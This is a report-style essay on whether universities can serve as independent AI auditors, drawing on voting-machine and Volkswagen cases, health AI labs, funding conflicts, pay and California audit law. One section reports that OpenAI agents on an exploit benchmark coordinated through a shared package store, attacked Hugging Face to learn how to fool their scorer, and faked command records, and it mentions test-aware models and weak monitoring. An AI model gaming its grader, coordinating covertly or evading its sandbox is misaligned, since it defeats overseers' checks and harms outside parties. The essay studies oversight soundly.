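A public authority can order an audit that the auditee cannot refuse. In 2007 California's new Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, ordered a review of electronic voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, which the state had already approved and counties were using. Her office contracted with the University of California, where Matt Bishop of the Davis campus and David Wagner of Berkeley led the work.

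Separate teams read the voting machines' source code, studied the manuals and tried to attack the machines, and specialists tested whether disabled voters could use them. The University of California provided the leaders, the contract and some of the experts, but many reviewers came from other universities or private firms.

The attackers got past the security of all three systems. The reviewers of Diebold's code found that malicious software could spread from one machine to others across a county. Bishop warned that the teams had worked under severe time pressure and had probably missed other flaws. The state published the reports within days of receiving them. In early August Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and restored it only under new conditions. For Diebold and Sequoia, the conditions mostly limited touch-screen machines to one per polling place, for voters with disabilities.

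Vendors and county officials objected that real attackers would not have the source code or unlimited time alone with a machine, and that polling-place procedures would stop them. They had a point, because showing that an attack is possible does little to establish how often it will happen. But the reviewers had found faults in the machines themselves, and election workers and vendors' own staff do get time alone with them. The university supplied evidence, and Bowen, an elected official, could weigh the objection because the decision belonged to the state.

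### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The Volkswagen case began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid West Virginia University about $50,000 to measure emissions from three diesel cars in ordinary driving. There was no suspicion of fraud at the time, and the council wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could meet strict American limits. Dan Carder led the team at the university's laboratory, which specialised in engines.

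The researchers obtained two Volkswagens and a BMW without the makers' help, put portable measuring equipment in the back and drove them around California, taking one Volkswagen to Seattle and back. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Yet both Volkswagens passed the standard test in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator.

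The team published its results in 2014 without naming the carmakers or accusing anyone of cheating, which it could not have proved without access to the software. California's regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency pressed Volkswagen for an explanation, tested more cars and rejected a recall that failed to fix the problem. The company admitted the cause only after they threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models. In September 2015 it said that its software detected the official test and reduced emissions while the test ran.

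The university found the anomaly cheaply and without privileged access. Regulators found the cause more than a year later, which required the power to stop Volkswagen from selling cars.

### Which features carry over to AI

Both cases had a payer with no stake in a favourable result, a university team with the right specialism and a regulator with the power to act. An AI audit could have all three. Much as Bowen did, a state could commission a university review, in this case by a medical school of the AI assistants used in hospitals, provided the state had the legal power to demand access.

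Other features are harder to reproduce. A vendor should not change an approved voting machine until the state approves the change, so the reviewers' findings applied to the machines in the polling place. The vendor of an AI product, or the developer of its underlying model, can alter it the week after an audit. Source code is also more informative for a voting machine than for an AI product, because an expert can read the machine's code line by line and see what it will do, but nobody can read a language model's weights that way.

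Carder's team compared one number with a legal limit, but no law limits how often a hospital assistant may leave a drug out of a summary. The cars also sent no data to Volkswagen, but every question put to a chatbot passes through its vendor's computers. The vendor can therefore notice the tester or close the account.

The trick carries over fairly well to AI. Goyal and colleagues mention growing concern about "eval-aware" models, which detect signs that they are being tested. The lesson of the road tests for AI is to test products in conditions that resemble ordinary use, preferably unannounced.

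### Assurance laboratories at American medical centres

These were one-off commissions. In December 2023 a group of American health researchers proposed a permanent national network of health AI assurance laboratories in the medical journal *JAMA*. Nigam Shah of Stanford was the lead author, and his co-authors included John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic and two federal officials. The laboratories, many of them presumably at large academic medical centres, would test AI tools on patient data from varied populations and report how well the tools worked. A hospital with no data scientists could then read a report instead of running its own study. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, took up the plan and in 2024 drafted a scheme for certifying laboratories.

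Medical centres have patient records and clinicians, which most outside auditors lack. Critics questioned whose interests the centres would serve. Some of them develop and sell AI tools, and the coalition's members included large technology companies. Start-ups feared that established rivals would judge their products, and Republican members of Congress warned of regulatory capture. Conflict-of-interest rules could stop a centre from testing its own tool, but they would not easily stop it from being too strict with a competitor's.

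A scientific objection may be more serious. A laboratory's data come from particular hospitals, and the very different cut-off scores for the Epic sepsis model showed how much that matters. A report from a distant laboratory could screen out bad products, but a hospital would still have to test the rest on its own patients. Small hospitals, which the network was meant to help, are the least able to do this testing.

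The plan lost its official support. The federal officials gave up their seats with the coalition in 2024, and leaders of the health department under President Trump publicly distanced themselves from it in 2025. That year the coalition turned to writing guidance with the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, on the responsible use of AI. At the end of 2025, no federal rule required an AI tool to have a laboratory's approval. Even under the plan, the laboratories would have reported on performance and left the decisions to hospitals and regulators.

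### The Singapore and Indian institutes

Singapore and India have gone further in giving universities an official role, though neither has made them auditors.

In 2024 Singapore's government named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI safety institute. The centre, already a publicly funded research unit, took on this national role while remaining part of the university. It researches how to test models, design them more safely and check where content came from, and it takes part in joint tests with other countries' institutes. It gives the government scientific advice, but its role does not include certifying products or ruling on whether a company complies with a standard.

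Singapore relied mostly on specialist companies to test finished products. In 2025 the government's AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. The government could have asked the country's university-based safety institute to examine those products, but it chose to build a market of testers instead. Cost and staff numbers may explain this choice just as well as any doubt about universities.

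India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025. The institute is a hub with partners in universities and other research bodies, and the government selects the partners' projects through open calls. Early projects included making models forget data at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, reducing bias at the National Institute of Technology in Raipur, and developing a tool for assessing fairness at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi, together with a government telecommunications centre. Some projects build tools for auditing algorithms, but the partners do not issue audit verdicts on products.

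Of the five jobs a university could do, both countries have chosen validating methods, with some testing of models. This avoids the conflicts of interest that come with paying clients, but someone else has to sign the conclusion about a particular hospital assistant.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had far deeper access than most academics get. In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as set, and they looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 of them did so, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

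Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse the event. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. No university took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and methods in enough detail that academics negotiating similar access could use it as a model.

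They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The agreement excluded the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. These omissions matter because OpenAI had said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, when the period under investigation ended.

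The investigators were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts, which were chosen by a much simpler rule and overlapped with the first set. These let them check how complete their evidence was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

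Any invited auditor could copy this technique. A second, independent set of records lets an auditor at least estimate what the company's selection leaves out, which the auditor can't know from that selection alone. The extra visits also corrected mistakes. For two visits the investigators thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of the agents' project, and on the third they learned that it was an agent's name.

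They found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In around 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked the record of a command. The fakes they spotted were small and obvious tests, but they might have missed subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation under the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

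The evidence was more than a thousand very long transcripts, too much for three investigators to read in six days. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits. OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold over the three visits and removed filters that had blocked their work. They could not have completed the investigation in the time without this help. But about 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators say the model made errors that they took a while to catch, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing. An auditor in this position depends on the auditee for both the evidence and the model that does most of the reading.

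Goyal and colleagues cite the limits on this investigation, including the investigators' inability to query the main model involved, as a warning about how little authority outside auditors have. That limit is less damning than it sounds, since OpenAI said it had also shut off its own researchers' access to the model. OpenAI's right to redact constrained the investigators more. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in the private version of the report, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report.

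METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and the three investigators write in a footnote that they were conscious they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. Whittaker's argument about capture implies that anyone who needs access will face this kind of pressure, and the investigators felt it even though they took no fee. University centres that hoped for a second invitation would feel it too, and few would be as frank about it.

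OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. It states that the outside assessment informed OpenAI's analysis, and that OpenAI had also engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The METR and Redwood team did not see this document before publication and had no mandate to check it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry, which would trace the behaviour to its source in training and test the planned remedies, could take weeks or months. OpenAI did not commission such an inquiry, which a university could probably staff more easily than a two-day visit that began on the day of the agreement.

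### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's October review had a smaller task and much less access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes considered Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their developer did not intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026 and called their review relatively lightweight.

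Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, not because of its training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. A critic with only the public version would have missed this, so access to even one document was useful.

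Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after its comments but did not alter any conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, but it is weak evidence about vetoes in general, because the public never hears of reviews that companies block.

METR had far better access for another assessment, published about two weeks later, but could disclose far less. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did not want confidential information to help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers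 therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it showed.

An academic centre would face the same bargain and might find it harder to accept, because its claim to authority depends on letting other experts check its reasoning. It should probably ask at least for the right to describe what a company has removed.

Whether METR is independent enough is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside because of conflicts of interest. The blunt wording of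 the October review suggests that these ties have not made METR lenient. But accountants have those rules because outsiders usually can't tell whether such ties have influenced an audit, and universities that send their graduates to the same companies would need similar rules. Gyges's point about authority applies to any invited auditor, even after the companies' promises in September 2026 to embed evaluators, because a company can withdraw a promise.

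Cotra (2026), one of the OpenAI investigators, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make structured claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and no settled method exists for measuring the risk. By that standard, the Hugging Face work was an investigation of facts rather than an audit. The pymetrics team had an easier job in one respect, because the company had made a numerical claim that four academics could check using the source code.

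## Surveys and records of university funding, staff and computing power

A university that audits AI products would have ties to AI companies to declare, as METR does. Funding records, payroll data and surveys give some idea of how common these ties are, and whether universities have the people and computers for audits. Most of this evidence covers computer scientists at well-known universities, and very little of it compares universities with audit firms or nonprofits.

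### Company money in computer science departments

The best-known count, in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), is now several years old. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of all 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many professors had made too little information public to tell whether they had such ties, so the paper's headline percentages cover only those with known records. The last two columns of the table give the lowest and highest possible shares for all 267, based on the paper's counts.

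| | Tie found, among those with known records | Share of whole group if nobody else had a tie | Share of whole group if everyone else did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct funding, all 267 faculty | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 73% |
| Direct funding, the 49 with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 71% |
| Any financial tie, all 267 faculty | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% | 91% |
| Any financial tie, the 49 with a paper on AI ethics | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% | 98% |

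"Any financial tie" includes a PhD fellowship, an internship or a past job. The 97% figure is probably too high because professors with ties were easier to classify. One award on a website was enough to show a tie, but ruling ties out required a fairly complete CV. People who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than AI researchers in general. Of the 83 AI researchers with known records, 48 (58%) had direct funding.

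The count covers whole careers and ignores amounts, so a small award from 2005 counts as much as a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla don't suggest that an old fellowship consciously biases a professor, and they warn that elite universities like these four attract more money than most. They compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which used research grants to improve its image and steer scientists away from studying the harms of smoking. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' intentions, but no comparable documents exist for AI.

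They favour cutting such ties over merely disclosing them. That rule would be stricter than necessary for an audit if it covered every technology company. A professor with a grant from Nvidia could reasonably test a hospital's AI assistant, as long as Nvidia had no stake in the vendor or the underlying model.

### Ties that papers do not disclose

The newest comparable study concerns research on social media, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or written papers with their employees. It counted only ties within the journal's own disclosure period of three to five years.

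They found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have spotted one in only 20%, even after checking the authors' affiliations and acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Academic editors handled 167 of the papers, and in about a third of those cases the editor had a recent tie that the published paper did not mention.

Only 21% of individual authors had ties to companies, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. However, authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had ties. A regulator that chose the most famous professor in a field as its auditor could therefore easily choose one of the least independent, while a less prominent colleague might have no ties.

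When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Anyone appointing an academic auditor should ask for a full CV and a signed declaration, because a web search that finds no company funding is weak evidence that there was none.

Papers with company ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation, and less common in research on how platforms work. One would expect this pattern if companies steered attention from their products to their users, but it doesn't prove that they did. They may simply have funded people who already studied misinformation. The study did not test whether tied papers reached more favourable conclusions. Tied papers got about twice as much attention as the others, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar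 advantage in AI research.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) recommends that journals check old papers for undisclosed ties and that journalists routinely ask scientists about company funding. Both would help, but an auditor's client needs to know about such ties before the audit starts.

### Grants, second jobs and campus licences

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) defines a conflict of interest as an interest that tends to make a researcher's judgement less reliable, whether or not the researcher ever acts on it. The disclosure form attached to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) is a good model for audits because, besides grants, it covers free computing power or model access, past and present jobs, shareholdings, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models.

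AI companies often give universities money and model access together. In March 2025 OpenAI announced NextGenAI, a group of 15 research institutions that would share $50 million in grants, computing funds and model access. The group included the University of Michigan, whose researchers had shown that Epic's sepsis model worked poorly. There is no evidence that the money affected any research there, but Michigan would have to declare it before auditing a clinical product that runs on an OpenAI model.

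Free model access is usually temporary. Adan and colleagues compared the published terms of the programmes that African evaluators had used, and none offered long-term access that renewed automatically. OpenAI and Anthropic both required researchers to apply again for each project. None of the commercial programmes published its rules on what researchers could publish, so a centre would have to ask about them before accepting access.

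Paid access can be cheap. Access for the psychophysics study cost about $70, which came from a Swiss public grant, and the study received nothing from AI companies. A large audit would cost more, but many centres could probably afford a modest test of a product's answers without accepting free credits.

Joint posts create a closer tie, because a company then pays the auditor's salary. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used to let established academics keep a part-time university post. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 US AI researchers to payroll records. Among those whose main job was at a university, the share with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The payroll records leave out most consulting and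 contract fees, the payments an audit client would most want to know about.

Professors may also own part of an AI company. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article on AI policy that did not disclose company roles held by five of its 17 authors. The five included a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of Databricks and Together.ai. An audit's result could raise or lower the value of a founder's shares, even if the founder had left the company's board.

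Universities also have ties to AI companies through contracts that their researchers may have had no part in. California State University agreed in 2025 to pay OpenAI about $17 million over 18 months to give ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. Northeastern University made Anthropic's Claude available to about 50,000 students and staff the same year. Northeastern, which audited pymetrics, would now find it harder to present itself as a neutral judge of a hiring tool built on Claude.

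A licence is a weaker tie than a grant in one way, because the university pays the company and so loses no income if a campus laboratory criticises the product. Administrators may still be embarrassed at having bought it. The tie is stronger if the company also gives the university a discount or research money.

Teaching programmes can involve several companies at once. *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (2026) describes one at the City University of New York in which companies such as Google and EY supplied the course material and their employees led sessions. The university recruited students and provided rooms. EY also sells audits, so an audit centre at the university could have ties to both a company it audits and a rival auditor.

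No study has used the same method to count these ties at university centres and rival auditors. The rivals do have them. Kalkar and colleagues report, for instance, that Anthropic worked with the consultancy Accenture to launch an evaluation business. The data therefore show that academics need checking for conflicts, but not that they have more conflicts than firms do.

### Dependence on government

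Governments fund much more academic research than AI companies do in some of the fields that matter for downstream audits. *Incentives Of EdTech* (2026), a review of research on language technology in education, found that 80 papers acknowledged support from government bodies and 20 acknowledged support from companies. Acknowledgements miss some company funding, as the social media study showed, but the gap is wide.

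Federal research funding in the United States has shrunk relative to the economy. Elephant in the Lab's *Corporate influence as the modern thought police of AI research* puts federally funded research and development at 1.86% of GDP in 1964 and 0.63% in 2022. The starting year was the height of the space race, and the figures cover much more than universities, so they are weak evidence about the budget of any AI centre.

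In April 2025 the Trump administration froze about $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected its demands on hiring, admissions and governance. A federal judge ruled in September that the freeze was unlawful. The administration also proposed cutting the 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American computer science, by more than half, though Congress passed a far smaller cut. Although none of this concerned AI audits, a centre can lose a federal grant over a dispute unrelated to its work, and a university under pressure may be reluctant to publish a harsh report on software that a federal agency uses.

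Harvard announced a hiring freeze in March 2025, citing uncertainty over federal policy. Gerstein and Mahajan (2026) report in *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* that Harvard's dean of science later got permission for at least five new posts by giving them an AI theme. The university wanted people who would apply AI in fields such as statistics and the life sciences, so money for AI on campus does not necessarily pay for testing AI products.

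A centre with several funders is safer than one with a single large grant, whether the money is public or private. A centre could also take government money to audit private products but decline it for audits of systems the government itself deploys.

### Pay and departures

Universities pay AI researchers much less than companies do, especially at the top. Akcigit and colleagues report that the best-paid 1% in industry earned about $1.9 million a year in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in universities, both in 2015 dollars. In 2001 the figures were $595,000 and $301,000. By 2019, 68% of AI researchers worked outside universities, up from 48% in 2001.

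The share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over roughly the 2010s. Among those under 40, it reached 6.6% in 2021. At that rate, a centre with six young AI researchers would lose one to industry about every two and a half years, on top of graduating students and staff who move to other universities. The centre could manage this if other people knew how to run the tests, but losing a postdoc who wrote all the software would be a serious problem. About 70% of the researchers who left for industry were still there five years later.

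These records stop in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They also count every employer other than a university or college as industry, so a professor who joined a hospital or a nonprofit evaluator would be counted as moving to industry. The top salaries are a poor guide to what an audit team would cost, since few auditors need to be among the highest-paid 1% of AI researchers.

Newer evidence consists mostly of names and rough counts. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese news article, repeats *The Atlantic*'s estimate that four leading AI companies employ at least 80 current or former professors. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the share of new AI PhDs entering industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, while the share entering academia fell from 42% to 20%.

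Some of the academics leaving for AI companies have the skills an audit needs. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张 summarises a report by The Information that Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois both joined Meta in July 2026. They had worked together on DecodingTrust, a widely cited academic test of how trustworthy OpenAI's GPT models were. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor, expected most colleagues on leave at AI companies not to return, because universities cannot match the companies' computing power.

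Companies now also recruit from faculties outside computer science. Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economics professors between May and July 2026, according to *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026). This slightly weakens the argument that these faculties are far removed from AI companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) worries that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern AI if professors and students keep leaving.

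By contrast, Palmer (2026), in *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*, reports strong demand for philosophers who specialise in AI, despite an otherwise bleak job market for the humanities. Philosophers could help decide how a companion chatbot should treat a lonely user, but a centre would still need someone to run the tests.

Commercial and nonprofit auditors compete with AI companies for the same staff. An accountancy firm can raise its fees to pay staff more, but a university with fixed salary scales cannot easily increase pay. For an audit of the hospital assistant, the doctors may be easier to keep than the engineers because AI companies need fewer doctors.

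### Computing power

Companies dominate the most expensive kind of AI research. Chesterman and Loy cite figures showing that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. They also note that in 2021 Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic AI research.

Academics report shortages of computing power. In 2024, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 researchers from 35 institutions about their computing resources. About two thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower, and about one in ten had access to Nvidia's H100 chips, then among the best available. The sample was small, and the questions were about training models, which takes far more computing power than testing a finished product.

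Public computing facilities have grown. Isambard-AI, a British government-funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The US National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives academics computing power and data, started in 2024. It relies partly on industry donations, including $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft and up to $1 million in model credits from OpenAI. An American centre that applied to this public programme could therefore still end up using credits donated by an AI company.

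Like the lie-detection experiments, downstream audits often need very little computing power. Adan and colleagues describe a Ugandan study of speech recognition that used about 20 hours of processor time, and a Spanish study of fetal ultrasound that ran on a single ordinary graphics card. A centre would need much more to retrain a large model or to run thousands of long tasks with AI agents.

### What auditors say they lack

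In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini identified 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved algorithm audits or was closely related to them. They received 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leading practitioners. Their recommendations included legally required audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, and possibly accreditation for auditors.

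The list of 438 people is the closest thing to a headcount of the profession, but it is a poor one because it mixed full-time auditors with people who only did related work. It also dates from before most foundation-model products existed. Nobody knows how many people could competently audit the hospital assistant today.

Victor Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and reviewed some 400 software tools for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2025). They found many tools for setting standards and measuring performance, but far fewer for discovering harms or getting anyone to act on the results. Universities could build the missing tools and keep them free, which would also benefit commercial auditors. Maintaining the tools would be difficult because a grant usually pays for building software and ends before the software needs updating.

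Adan and colleagues cite both surveys as evidence that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protection. Auditors' support for more mandatory audits is unsurprising, since they have an interest in them. Their accounts of what gets in the way of their work are more useful, and none of these obstacles would disappear if a university employed them.

### Who controls the tests

Many of these shortages result from who controls the resources. Adan and colleagues studied this control in twelve African evaluation projects by coding two kinds of authority. Design authority meant deciding what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority meant controlling the money, data, computers and model access for the funded period, so that no provider could withdraw them at will. Three researchers coded each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

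| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of the African evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | The institutes' multilingual test, two medical studies | None in the first, not assessed in the others |
| Shared | Outsiders | Kenya's part in the test of AI agents | Minimal |
| African team | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
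| African team | Partly the African team | Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | Partial |
| African team | African team | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |
| African team | Nobody, as the team ran no models | A critique of HealthBench, a review of AI in universities | No level given, as independence covered only the critique or review itself |

Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the resources were never more than partly independent. SAfriSenti, a study of South African tweets, shows that controlling the resources does not have to be expensive. Its university team used its own computers, paid for some cloud services and had no outside funding, though it depended on volunteers to label the data. IrokoBench had more support, from five separate short-term sources, but its team had less control over the resources.

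To see whether poverty explained the pattern, Adan and colleagues also coded the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Neither Kenya nor Canada, a rich country, had any documented model runs, so money cannot be the whole explanation. The division of labour may have been voluntary, and the published reports may omit some of what the smaller participants did.

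In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, the automated judges' scores differed from those of human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model used as judge. The automated judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's researchers were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but the lead institute controlled the scoring.

A medical school could easily end up in Kenya's position. If its doctors write test questions for the hospital assistant and the vendor runs and scores them, the school contributes its expertise and name to a test it doesn't control. The school could fix much of the problem at little cost by running the questions itself on an account it pays for.

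None of the eight projects with an African evaluator documented every minimum condition in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard for independent evaluation. Adan and colleagues suspect that few academic evaluations anywhere would meet that bar, and they plan to study evaluators in rich countries next. Until someone does, the twelve cases are a useful warning for European and American universities, but they don't show how those universities perform.

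### Public trust in universities

Americans want independent checks on AI, but the polls give little indication of who they think should do them. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University in which 86% favoured making AI developers meet "independent safety standards", even if that slowed development. In a 2025 poll by Fathom, 56% trusted "independent subject matter experts" to develop safeguards, and 67% had a positive impression of independent verification organisations. Fathom campaigns for such organisations, and few respondents probably knew much about them beforehand, so the 67% figure probably depends heavily on how the pollster described them. Respondents could also have taken "independent subject matter experts" to mean professors, accountants or nonprofit staff.

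In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, working with the University of Oxford, asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI "in the best interests of the public". University researchers came first, with 50% expressing a great deal or a fair amount of confidence, just ahead of the US military at 49%. But people who trust universities to build AI may not trust them to audit a company's product.

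In a 2023 survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG, 17,000 people in 17 countries rated their confidence in organisations to develop, use and govern AI in the public interest. They had the most confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations, and about a third had little or no confidence in governments or companies. Academics ran the survey, and the result favoured institutions like theirs. It did not favour KPMG, which funded the survey and sells AI audits.

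Trust in American universities has become partisan. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which promotes higher education, 42% of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in higher education, down from 57% in 2015. Among Democrats it was 61%, and among Republicans 26%. A university's report that a chatbot is politically biased might persuade only one of these groups, while a report that it gives wrong drug doses might persuade both, since anyone can check a dose.

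## What laws and voluntary agreements say about who may audit, and what they have produced

A university's legal standing as an auditor depends on laws and on the terms companies set when they hire auditors voluntarily, not on public trust. Few of these laws mention universities. Laws that require an AI audit mostly cover either the largest models or a single kind of product, so a university could qualify as an auditor and still find that nobody has to hire one.

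### California's two laws

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Under the first, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations. The law defines an AI auditor as a "person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit, or corporation" that audits on behalf of a third party. A university can therefore apply on the same terms as an accountancy firm. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, and must consult academic institutions, among others. Its working groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

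The law allows the auditee to pay the auditor reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. An AI vendor in California will still be able to put pressure on its auditor, because it can hire someone else the next year. The factories in Gujarat had the same option, so they did not need to tie an auditor's fee to a clean reading.

Companies do not have to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but does not settle the case. Earlier drafts gave companies much more protection, at one stage a complete defence and later a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Dropping those provisions was better for injured people but removed companies' strongest reason to buy an audit. Demand for audits will have to come from other laws, insurers or customers.

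The definition of a covered audit also changed. In an earlier draft, the auditor assessed whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the enacted law, the auditor assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That work is closer to what accountants already do. A medical school that measured how often the hospital assistant gave dangerous answers could contribute evidence about whether the vendor's controls worked, but the error rate would no longer be the main subject of the audit.

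The second law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. This law defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation and does not list academic institutions. That probably matters little for the University of California, whose governing board is legally a corporation, or for most private universities. A public university without corporate status would have a weaker case for qualifying as an auditor, though the agency could settle the question by regulation.

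Most outside testing, such as the *Gender Shades* study, needs no registration because it does not assess controls that state law requires. The law is less clear about a professor who, without being hired, examines whether a company's controls satisfy a California statute. The definition of an auditor covers only people working for someone else, but the ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person". Regulators would probably not pursue such a professor, but a cautious university lawyer might want written confirmation.

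A registered auditor must give the auditee a signed report that covers the scope, results and limits of the audit, including any important gaps in access. The auditor must keep the supporting records for ten years. The law does not require anyone to publish the report, so a university that wants to publish it will have to negotiate the right to do so. Unlike universities, licensed accountants automatically meet the independence requirements if they follow their profession's rules. They also meet the report requirements this way if their reports cover the required subjects.

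### A university with a gift or a campus licence

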